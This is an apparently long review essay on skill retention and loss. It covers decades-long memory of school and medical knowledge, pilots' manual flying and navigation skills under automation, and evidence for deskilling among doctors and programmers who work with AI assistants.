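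*Very Long-Term Retention of Basic Science Knowledge in Doctors After Graduation* (2011), by Eugène Custers and Olle ten Cate, compared medical students' knowledge of basic science with that of doctors who had graduated up to several decades earlier. Basic science covers subjects such as physiology and biochemistry, which students learn before most of their clinical training. The students answered about 40% of the questions correctly, and doctors with many years in practice answered 25 to 30% correctly. After adjusting for knowledge the doctors had used or relearned since, their score was about 15 to 20%.

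By those numbers, doctors who hadn't used the material retained about 40% to 50% of the students' level. They had probably kept a smaller share of what they originally knew, since the students had already had time to forget some of it. Even an education as long and demanding as medical school doesn't by itself protect everything in the curriculum from being forgotten.

How long a person practises each piece of knowledge may matter more than how long their education lasts. A single test at the end of training wouldn't show this. Arthur and colleagues describe a 1979 study by Bahrick in which people with earlier experience of the material retained it better, even though everyone had performed equally well immediately after training.

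### Does the loss really stop?

The plateau could be real, or it could result from how researchers have looked for it. The most obvious alternative explanation is that people kept practising. Someone who last took Spanish 20 years ago may have since watched Spanish films or travelled in Mexico, and few people could accurately report such exposure decades later.

Bahrick replies that he asked people about reading, writing, speaking and listening, and most reported so little use that it had no detectable effect on their scores. Regular practice is therefore an unlikely explanation, though people may have forgotten occasional exposure. Use can still matter a lot. Before Custers and ten Cate adjusted for it, the doctors in their study seemed to know perhaps 50% more than they had retained without using the knowledge.

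The people who agree to take such a test may also remember more than those who decline, since a person who remembers no Spanish has a good reason to refuse. If this bias is the same at every interval, the researchers will overestimate how much people remember, but the curve will keep its shape. The bias would create a false plateau only if it grew as the interval lengthened. That is possible, because someone who has forgotten everything after 30 years may be less willing to take part than someone who finished studying last year.

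Bahrick and Hall partly address concerns about ability. In their data, people with better grades and higher university entrance test scores did better overall but lost their mathematics at almost the same rate as others. More able volunteers at the longer intervals would therefore raise scores there without making any individual forget more slowly. Adjusting for grades and test scores can remove much of that distortion, but not the effect of an interest in mathematics that led some people both to take calculus and to keep thinking about algebra.

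Multiple-choice and other recognition tests can make retention look better because people guess some answers correctly. On a test with five options per question, someone who knows nothing averages 20%. If scores fall from 84% to 52%, people seem to have kept 62% of what they knew. Correcting for guessing shows that they knew 80% of the answers at first and 40% later, so they kept half. Bahrick also found lasting knowledge on recall tests, where guessing helps much less, so guessing can't explain the whole plateau, though the choice of test affects its height.

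All four studies also compared different people at different intervals, which is a harder problem. Someone whose last Spanish course was 50 years earlier had different teachers, textbooks and grading standards from someone who had just finished. If the older courses were more demanding, their students may have started with more knowledge and lost more of it, and the comparison would hide that loss.

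Bahrick adjusted for the number of courses people had taken and their grades, but a B from the 1930s may not represent the same knowledge as a B from the 1980s. Conway and colleagues reduced this problem by recruiting everyone from one university's course. Only testing the same people repeatedly would remove it, but the tests would also give them practice.

The psychologist Ulric Neisser accepted Bahrick's findings but questioned his explanation. In *Interpreting Harry Bahrick's Discovery* (1984), he argued that people may retain a general understanding of Spanish and use it to reconstruct particular answers, instead of storing each answer permanently. This would explain why more training helps so much, since someone who understands the language's structure can work out a word or ending they don't remember. It would also explain why isolated facts, such as the names of psychologists, fade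 sooner.

A plateau is hard to distinguish from a very slow decline, even with a perfect set of scores. On the earlier power curve, a person would have 52% of their gain left after six years and 40% after 36. The curve never levels off, but over those 30 years it falls by only about 0.4 percentage points a year. In a study that compares different people at each interval, that decline could easily look like no loss.

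Bahrick argued that the pattern of forgetting has a real break. In his analysis, some knowledge was lost within about six years and some lasted at least 25 years, but almost none was lost in between. A smooth power curve wouldn't produce this gap. However, he inferred the gap from statistically adjusted group averages and never observed when any one person forgot a particular word.

There is good evidence that loss slows greatly after the first few years, since the same pattern appears for a language and a university psychology course, even though the students and tests were different. The evidence that loss eventually stops is much weaker. The amount retained also varies enormously. People who went on to calculus kept nearly all of their algebra, while classmates who had once been just as good at it kept almost none.

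## Do pilots who rely on autopilots lose the ability to fly by hand?

Airline pilots rarely stop flying for long, but computers now do much of the flying. Pilots therefore get partial practice, meaning occasional or incomplete use of a skill, rather than the complete break examined in most retention studies. Pilots who seldom fly by hand seem to get worse at it, and many struggle to navigate or diagnose faults without the computers. Researchers have usually tested these pilots only once, so it is harder to say how much skill they have lost.

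*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly their approach to East Midlands airport in England by hand. They forgot to switch the cockpit guidance to its approach setting, so it never prompted them to descend. When they realised they were slightly too high, they turned the guidance off and continued with the basic instruments. They had enough distance left to recover, but the pilot could not hold a steady path or speed, and the aircraft landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators found no fault with the aircraft and concluded that the pilot's inadequate hand-flying had contributed significantly to the accident.

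### What the computers take over

Several systems share the work on a modern airliner:

- The autopilot moves the flight controls, and the autothrottle adjusts engine power.
- The flight director calculates which control movements will keep the aircraft on course and displays them as cues for the pilot to follow.
- The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg. A moving map shows where the aircraft is on the planned route.
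- An alerting system monitors the instruments, identifies failures and often recommends a remedy.

A pilot who turns off the autopilot but keeps the flight director moves the controls herself, following the computer's cues. Flying on "raw data" means using neither. She reads speed, height, heading and position from separate instruments and works out how to move the controls. Near the runway, two radio beams guide her. The localizer shows whether she is left or right of the centreline, and the glide slope shows whether she is too high or too low. Cockpit displays show how far she is from each beam in units called dots.

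Without the flight management computer, she also has to navigate by radio beacons. She tunes each beacon, sets a course to it, notices when she has reached it and looks up the next step on a chart.

### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The seven captains and nine first officers averaged 17,844 hours of flying, including 623 in the previous year. They had spent 73% of their flying time in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each flew for most of a five-hour session with a copilot who worked for the researchers and followed instructions but offered no advice.

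In the hand-flying test, the flight management computer stored the route, and the pilots followed it with different amounts of help. The researchers counted a significant error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale. The table shows combined results for course, speed and altitude. A missed approach means climbing away from the runway instead of landing.

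| Phase of flight | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 3% (5 of 144) | 11% (16 of 144) | 9% (13 of 144) |
| Approach | not tested | 0% (0 of 128) | 5% (6 of 128) |
| Missed approach | not tested | 5% (3 of 64) | 23% (15 of 64) |

Pilots flying on raw data had most of their trouble during the missed approach, when they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director. (The article's text reverses this comparison, but its table and odds ratio agree with each other.) The errors on the arrival may not all reflect weak handling, because Casner and colleagues suspect a problem with the autothrottle, or with pilots' understanding of it, when pilots use it without the autopilot.

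All 16 pilots said they had practised raw-data flying a lot in their original training. Eleven still flew at least sometimes with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two did so with both off. Pilots who reported more recent practice did not perform significantly better on the arrival or approach. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots had kept their hand-flying skills reasonably well, though they were somewhat rusty.

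That describes the approach fairly but makes the missed approach sound better than it was. The finding about practice is also weak evidence, because comparing two pilots with 14 could miss a large benefit. In Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014), John Hansman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology defended the study's size, pointing out that realistic simulator experiments are difficult and very expensive. A study of 16 pilots can reveal a common weakness, but it is too small to explain why only some pilots have it.

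### Keeping track of position

The researchers then took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacon. All 16 had learned to do this early in their careers, and none still practised it.

| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
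| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots could still operate the equipment. They made the serious errors when they didn't check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. Four read a lower altitude aloud from the chart but didn't descend to it. Only one pilot finished without any of these errors.

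Casner and colleagues report that pilots did better at hand-flying than at navigating, but the gap is smaller than their summary implies. Pilots made significant errors on 17% of the navigation tasks (27 of 160) and 10% of the raw-data flying tasks (34 of 336). Because there were more flying tasks, pilots averaged more errors on them, about 2.1 each against 1.7. But when pilots missed an altitude while navigating for themselves, they were off by an average of 4,686 feet, compared with 732 feet on the raw-data arrival.

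### Finding a fault

In the last part of the test, the researchers secretly disabled the alerting system and introduced three instrument faults. In two of them, other instruments still gave the correct reading. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their altitude |
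| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their heading |
| All airspeeds wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

Noticing a fault was not the only difficulty. With the faulty altimeter, all five pilots who failed to check the other altimeters strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who checked. Those seven probably checked too late or didn't act on what they saw.

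The heading fault was the hardest to diagnose, and seven of the 16 pilots failed to work it out. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, wrongly calls it the easiest.

The false airspeeds were the most dangerous fault. Just before a wing stalls (loses most of its lift), a stick shaker vibrates the control column as a warning. At the first warning, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only 5 added power. Half the pilots had at most 2 warnings before they resolved the problem, and the others had between 4 and 13.

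Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may repeat a few familiar failures, so pilots learn those cases but not how to investigate a new one. That would be consistent with skills fading without practice, but some of the pilots may never have had this skill, since three did not agree that their original training had given them considerable practice with such problems.

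### Attention while the autopilot flies

Pilots can still exercise their judgement while the computers fly if they follow what the computers are doing, as airlines expect them to. For example, when the flight management computer works out where to begin a descent, the crew should check the answer with a rough calculation of their own.

To find out whether pilots do follow along, an experimenter asked them roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the immediate task, the flight more generally (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated. Unrelated thoughts made up 20% of the answers with the autopilot on, 12% when pilots flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew by hand on raw data. In the navigation test, the figures were 20% with the flight management computer and 5% without it.

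Mind-wandering had no significant correlation with hand-flying errors. But pilots who reported more of it made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings when the airspeed readings were false (0.76). These estimates are rough because there were only 16 pilots. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.1 to 0.8 for navigation errors and 0.4 to 0.9 for stall warnings.

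Casner and colleagues think that pilots who let their minds drift while the computers navigate stop exercising their navigation skills and gradually lose them. This is plausible, and it would mean that watching a machine attentively can preserve some of the ability to do the task without it. But distractible pilots may lose their place more often when navigating, regardless of how much they have practised. The study could not separate these explanations, but an experiment could do so by having one group of pilots check the computer's navigation at every step for a year while another group flew as usual.

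This habit would be hard to keep up. Casner and colleagues point to growing evidence that people struggle to stay focused on an automated system that rarely fails, and question whether training can improve this. Casner told Inside Science that "the more capable the automation gets, the worse the problem gets", because the pilot is less and less involved in the flying.

### No rate of loss from a single test

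Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they had no earlier score to compare with. A pilot who flew past the missed approach point may have forgotten how to keep track of her position, or she may never have been good at it. Flying into an unfamiliar airport may also have contributed. The researchers chose Memphis because most of the pilots had never been there.

The study has no retention interval either. The survey found that none of the pilots still practised navigating by beacon, but not how long each had gone without practice, which may have been two years for some and 20 for others.

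For the same reason, the results can't prove that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. Keeping track of position may always have been the harder task. Most of the pilots also still flew by hand at times, while none navigated by beacon, so practice may partly explain why they did better at hand-flying.

Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, nevertheless credits Casner and colleagues with finding that cognitive skills decline by about 30% after four months without practice. They reported no such figure, and the four months seem to come from an older study that they describe. Leonidov then assumes a loss of 50% instead of 30% and puts it into the exponential forgetting formula:

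k = −ln(0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.173 a month

At that rate, a pilot would fall to 80% of her original skill after 1.3 months. A 30% loss would give a rate of 0.089 and an interval of 2.5 months. A table in the article lists a recommended training interval of 2.5 to 3 months for a decay rate of 0.173, but the formula predicts that only 60 to 65% of the skill would remain by then. The calculation therefore doesn't support training every three months, though doing so may well be a good idea for other reasons.

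### Pilots after months without flying

In a 1971 experiment summarised by Casner and colleagues, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments until they were proficient, then retested them after four months without flying. The trainees could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well if they had learned these skills thoroughly. But they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations.

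According to Leonidov, Prophet similarly found in 1976 that pilots kept much of their physical skill after six months without practice, but that their cognitive skills deteriorated faster.

This evidence that the mental side of flying fades first is better than a single test, and it fits the theory that people forget facts before habits. But it comes from complete breaks from practice, and the 1971 experiment used people who had only just become proficient. An airline captain with decades of experience who watches the computers navigate every week might lose less skill, or lose it more slowly.

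The two kinds of skill are also hard to separate. Childs and Spears warned in 1986 that when pilots get worse at reading their instruments, their control movements deteriorate too. The expert pilots Ebbatson interviewed said they relied on a detailed mental model of the aircraft to predict how it would respond. Poor anticipation may therefore cause some of what looks like clumsy handling.

### Recent practice and career experience

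Ebbatson looked for a link between hand-flying skill and practice in 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline. The pilots took a deliberately hard simulator test just after their regular licence check. Each had to follow the radio beams towards the runway, find it hidden by cloud, and climb away again, with one engine shut down, in a crosswind, and without autopilot, flight director or autothrottle.

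An examiner judged that 78% of the pilots flew as well as the airline wanted. The other 22% were noticeably weaker but tolerable, and none had failed the official check. Asked about the effect of flying highly automated aircraft, 77% of the pilots said their manual skills had deteriorated.

The pilots had between 500 and 17,900 hours of commercial flying, but their total hours did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month, however, kept a steadier speed on the approach (a significant correlation of −0.44 with the variation in speed). The number of manual approaches ranged from none to 10, with an average of three. Ebbatson concluded that recent hand-flying influences performance more than long-term experience of it.

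The statistics support this less firmly than the thesis suggests. The thesis lists 12 significant correlations for recent practice and six for career hours on less automated aircraft, but the p-values match a one-sided test for recent practice and a stricter, two-sided test for career hours. If both are tested two-sided, recent practice has five significant correlations and career hours still have six. The thesis uses 74 measures of flying, so about four would be expected to reach significance by chance.

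The evidence still favors recent practice, because steady speed is one of the five and matters a great deal for safety. The six correlations with career hours all concern how pilots moved the controls, not how accurately the aircraft flew. But pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often, which could explain some of the link between recent practice and skill.

### Long-haul and short-haul crews

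Long-haul pilots make a natural comparison group because a 12-hour flight has only one landing. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from a major European airline. The airline chose almost all of them at random and scheduled the test as part of their work. This is a strength because confident pilots may be more likely to volunteer.

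| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Outside licensing limits in the test | 26% (7 of 27) | 7% (2 of 30) |

The pilots approached Munich in the early hours, had to break off, and then lost the autopilot and flight director before the second attempt. To stay within the licensing limits, they had to keep within one dot of each radio beam. The captains' typical deviation was about two and a half times the first officers' on the localizer and more than twice theirs on the glide slope.

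The difference in typical deviations is too large to explain by chance. The difference in the share of pilots outside the limits is less certain, with a p-value of about 0.07 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups.

The captains had much less recent practice than the first officers, but they were also 20 years older on average and had left flight school longer ago. They flew a simulated Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the first officers' A320. Their last two simulator sessions had focused on command decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

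In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet predicted accuracy best, and the long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total experience or time since flight school. Since both fleets included both ranks, seniority alone can't explain the result. The difference could partly reflect aircraft type, which varies with fleet, but this is the best evidence that a lack of recent hand-flying makes pilots less accurate.

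It doesn't give a monthly rate of loss either. The long-haul pilots had not stopped flying by hand, and nobody compared the same pilots before and after they joined a long-haul fleet.

### How far the studies disagree

Casner and colleagues describe hand-flying skills as largely intact, while other researchers report serious weaknesses. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. They performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot certificate, the licence that airline captains hold. Haslbeck and colleagues add that Gillen's pilots had overrated their own skills. They also cite a 1995 experiment by Veillette, in which pilots accustomed to automated aircraft strayed significantly further from the ideal path than pilots accustomed to older aircraft.

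Much of the disagreement comes from how far off the radio beams a pilot had to be before researchers counted an error. Casner and colleagues counted one only when the needle reached the end of its scale, usually two dots or more, while Haslbeck and colleagues used the licensing limit of one dot. On the raw-data approach, two of Casner's 16 pilots (13%) went off the glide slope by the looser standard, compared with eight of the 57 (14%) in Haslbeck's German test by the stricter one. Casner's pilots therefore look no better than Haslbeck's, even though the article about them is more reassuring.

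The studies also had different aims. Gillen and Haslbeck tested whether pilots' handling met a fixed standard, whereas Casner compared handling with navigation and fault-finding. So a pilot's handling could be below the licensing standard but still better than her ability to keep track of her position.

### Planning a flight with and without a computer

An experiment on flight planning came closer to a before-and-after test of automation. Researchers taught 59 American university students with no experience of the task to calculate headings, speeds, distances and fuel with an E6-B, a circular slide rule that pilots use. Each student trained until they scored 100% on a practice test. Five sessions followed, two weeks apart, and 46 students completed them all.

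Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. In the three sessions between, one group kept using it, another used an app that did the calculations, and a third alternated between the two.

| Middle sessions | Students | First session | Last session | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule | 18 | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% | −36 |
| App | 16 | 77% | 37% | −40 |

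Using the app preserved skill less well than doing the calculations. The app group's score fell twice as much as the slide-rule group's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.045). The app group also found the last session more demanding than the first, while the slide-rule group did not.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because the groups started at different levels. Chance could explain the gap between the final scores of 50% and 37%. The experiment also had no group that did nothing for eight weeks, so it can't show whether using the app preserved any skill. Even the students who used the slide rule every time got worse after the first session, then stayed level. They never found out which answers were wrong, so they had no good way to improve.

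The students were beginners who had learned the task in one training session, and experienced pilots would probably lose less. Six pilots interviewed for the study said that working out routes by hand had taught them to notice when a computer's answer looked wrong. Noticing such errors may be the more important skill to keep, but the experiment measured only whether students could calculate the right answer themselves.

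### What regulators ask for

American rules on recent experience reflect the older research on complete breaks from flying. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly under visual rules, as long as they carry no passengers. The limit is six months for flying under instrument rules, which is more mentally demanding.

Such limits make sense for someone who stops flying, but they don't cover pilots who keep flying and practice only some of their skills. Casner's 16 pilots had flown an average of 13 hours in the week before the test, and none had kept up navigation by beacon.

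Regulators have since turned to hand-flying itself. Leonidov summarises their main recommendations:

- In 2013, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended including manual flying in every pilot's refresher training, and encouraged it on ordinary flights where practical.
- In 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended that airlines allow and even encourage pilots to disconnect the autopilot as often as they safely can.
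- In 2022, the FAA issued guidance that treats manual flying as the foundation of a pilot's other technical skills. It recommends practice with different combinations of systems switched off, including the flight director.

Airlines must also train pilots to recover from upsets, such as an unexpected steep bank or a stall. But Leonidov reports that current rules do not specifically require manual practice more often than the yearly proficiency check, and that the checks tend to focus on managing the automation. Ebbatson's results suggest that these checks are a weak safeguard, since more than a fifth of the pilots who had just passed one flew noticeably below the standard the airline wanted.

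Pilots seem to want more practice flying by hand. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, surveyed pilots for its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report*. According to Leonidov, 96% agreed that strong manual skills are essential for safety, and 55% said they had very limited opportunities to fly by hand in routine operations.

Casner and colleagues think that switching off the autopilot but still following the flight director probably isn't enough to keep up a pilot's skill at scanning the instruments. Flying this way also gives her little practice at keeping track of her position if the moving map is still on. They recommend some practice flying on raw data, without the flight director, and separate practice at navigation and diagnosis, which computer-based simulators might provide without the expense of a full cockpit.

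### Is flying safer with automation anyway?

One could accept these findings and still think that automation is worth the loss of skill. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, says that automation has generally made flying safer while reducing manual practice. In the 747 experiment, pilots made significant errors on 3% of the arrival tasks with the autopilot and on about 10% without it.

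The objection is a good argument against going back to flying everything by hand, but it doesn't show that losing the skill is harmless. Automation can prevent many accidents while making a few others more likely. Suppose pilots have to take over unexpectedly on one flight in 100,000, and rusty skills raise the chance of a crash on those flights from 1% to 3%. That would add 0.2 crashes per million flights. If automation prevented one crash per million flights, it would still be well worth having, but better practice could prevent some of the remaining crashes.

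It is not known how much the loss of manual flying skill harms safety. Leonidov reports that loss of control in flight accounted for about 3% of aviation incidents between 2012 and 2016 but nearly a third of fatal accidents, and that it killed 949 people. In Leonidov's own count of 73 such events from 2010 to 2024, poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs were mentioned in the reports on 41 (56%).

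These figures show that pilots' handling of emergencies matters, but not that a lack of practice caused the failures. Well-practised pilots can also be surprised, misread the situation and make the wrong movement. Estimating the effect of lost skill would require data on how often pilots with different amounts of recent practice recovered from similar emergencies.

Practising on passenger flights is also risky. Some of the pilots Ebbatson interviewed described a catch-22 in which turning off the automation adds to their workload and makes it easier to stray from the planned path, while leaving it on lets their skills fade. Pilots can reduce the risk by flying by hand in good weather and light traffic. A simulator is safer for practising emergencies, including the navigation and instrument failures that Casner's pilots struggled with.

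## Does working with an automated assistant keep a skill in practice?

Unlike the studies of airline pilots, studies of people who work with artificial intelligence (AI) usually compare participants' scores with earlier scores or with those of a group that worked without help. But a low score without the assistant can still have more than one cause.

### Loss, non-acquisition and withdrawal

Suppose a radiologist reads scans with software that marks suspicious areas, and she reads them badly on the day it breaks down. She may have lost the ability to spot tumours. If she trained with the software from the start, she may never have developed that ability. Or she may still have it but be used to waiting for the marks, in which case she should be back to normal after a few days without them.

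Medical writers call the loss of a skill "deskilling" and the failure to acquire one "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits both terms to Berzin and Topol, who also describe "mis-skilling", or learning bad habits from a system's mistakes. Their list doesn't include the temporary drop in performance when help is withdrawn, which is easy to mistake for deskilling.

| Cause of the low score | Study that would show it |
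|---|---|
| Loss | Test experienced people without help, randomly assign half of them to work with the assistant for months, then test everyone without it |
| Non-acquisition | Randomly assign beginners to learn with or without the assistant, then test everyone without it, preferably weeks later |
| Withdrawal | Switch the assistant off, test people at once, and test them again after a few days of working without it |

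A fast recovery suggests a withdrawal effect, although quickly relearning a faded skill would look much the same. The length of exposure also helps distinguish the two. An established skill doesn't fade in an hour, so a drop in performance after one short session with an assistant can't be due to fading.

### Unassisted colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

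Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system between 25 November and 14 December 2021. After that, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from roughly the three months before the change with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

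The 19 doctors were very experienced. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% (226) | 22.4% (145) | 25.3% (186) |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but advanced adenomas are too rare for the study to rule out a moderate difference.

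Doctors also found adenomas less often when using AI than they had before its introduction. That difference could be due to chance, but it raises the possibility that something else lowered detection both with and without AI.

### What else changed that winter

Workload is one possible explanation. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, even though the researchers left out 100 at each centre. Busy doctors may hurry, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

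The later group also included more men and more sedated patients. Budzyń and colleagues argue that this makes the fall more striking, since both would normally raise the detection rate. But sedation made no significant difference in their data, and the later patients were slightly younger (a median of 59 against 62), which would lower the rate. The adjusted result suggests that age and sex weren't responsible for the fall, but it can't rule out workload or the season.

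The fall was also much larger among the five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 male doctors, the rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. The five women therefore account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average on their own, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why the centres with the highest initial rates showed the largest falls.

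Outside experts were also cautious. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling and called this one an early signal.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that the journal printed under the study's own title, offered a different interpretation. They suggested that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may spend more of their attention on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each growth. In their view, this "skill reallocation" is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors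 need when the system is off or wrong. The reply from Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describes their study as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive answer, and calls for rigorous trials.

Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason. The doctors performed 648 unassisted examinations in the second period, about four-fifths as many as in the first. A skill still used that often shouldn't fade much in three months.

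A change in attention fits better than forgetting, which would make this closer to a withdrawal effect. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps, and another in which doctors detected fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support. Both effects could occur without doctors forgetting how to recognise a tumour.

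### No lasting loss in Norway or Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a trial better suited to detecting a lasting loss of skill, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

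The researchers recorded how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of growth.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, so any deskilling might disappear once doctors stop using AI.

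This is the best null result on the subject, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. AI also hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. People who ignore an assistant keep practising, so we can't tell from their results what happens to people who depend on one.

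The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Adjusted for differences between patients, their performance after the AI phase was almost the same as before it. But an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and beginners might have improved over that time anyway. The trial had no group learning without AI, so it can't show whether AI slowed their learning.

The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, resembles the Polish one more closely. One hospital installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, and the doctors worked both with and without it for three years. The analysis covered 4,712 examinations, half of them unassisted. Fifty-three doctors performed them, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Unassisted detection did not decline. Doctors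 who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before AI was installed continued to improve in their unassisted examinations, while those with lower rates showed no significant change.

If alternating between assisted and unassisted work were enough to harm performance, the Japanese doctors should have got worse too. But over three years they could have improved for other reasons, which could hide a small harmful effect. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese group suggests that skills learned with AI may have carried over to unassisted work. The group also accepts that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to allow a firm conclusion.

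A small Polish study points the same way for trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI had better quality measures in their later work than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study is about learning a skill rather than losing it, and it included only six doctors, so ordinary differences in ability could easily explain the result.

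### Programmers learning a new library

The clearest evidence of people not learning a skill in the first place comes from software. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied programmers learning Trio, a collection of ready-made code for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. According to Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who used the programming language Python at least weekly but had never used Trio.

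Participants did a 10-minute warm-up without AI, then spent up to 35 minutes building two features with Trio. During this main task, one group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other group coded by hand. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the hand-coding group 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. (Anthropic describes this as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the hand-coders' score.) The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

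These programmers couldn't have lost their knowledge of Trio, because they started with none. Not having the assistant during the quiz may have hurt their scores, but most of the gap probably reflects what they hadn't learned. The programmers who coded by hand ran into more errors with Trio and had to fix them, which Anthropic suggests improved their debugging.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

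| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Gradually handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |

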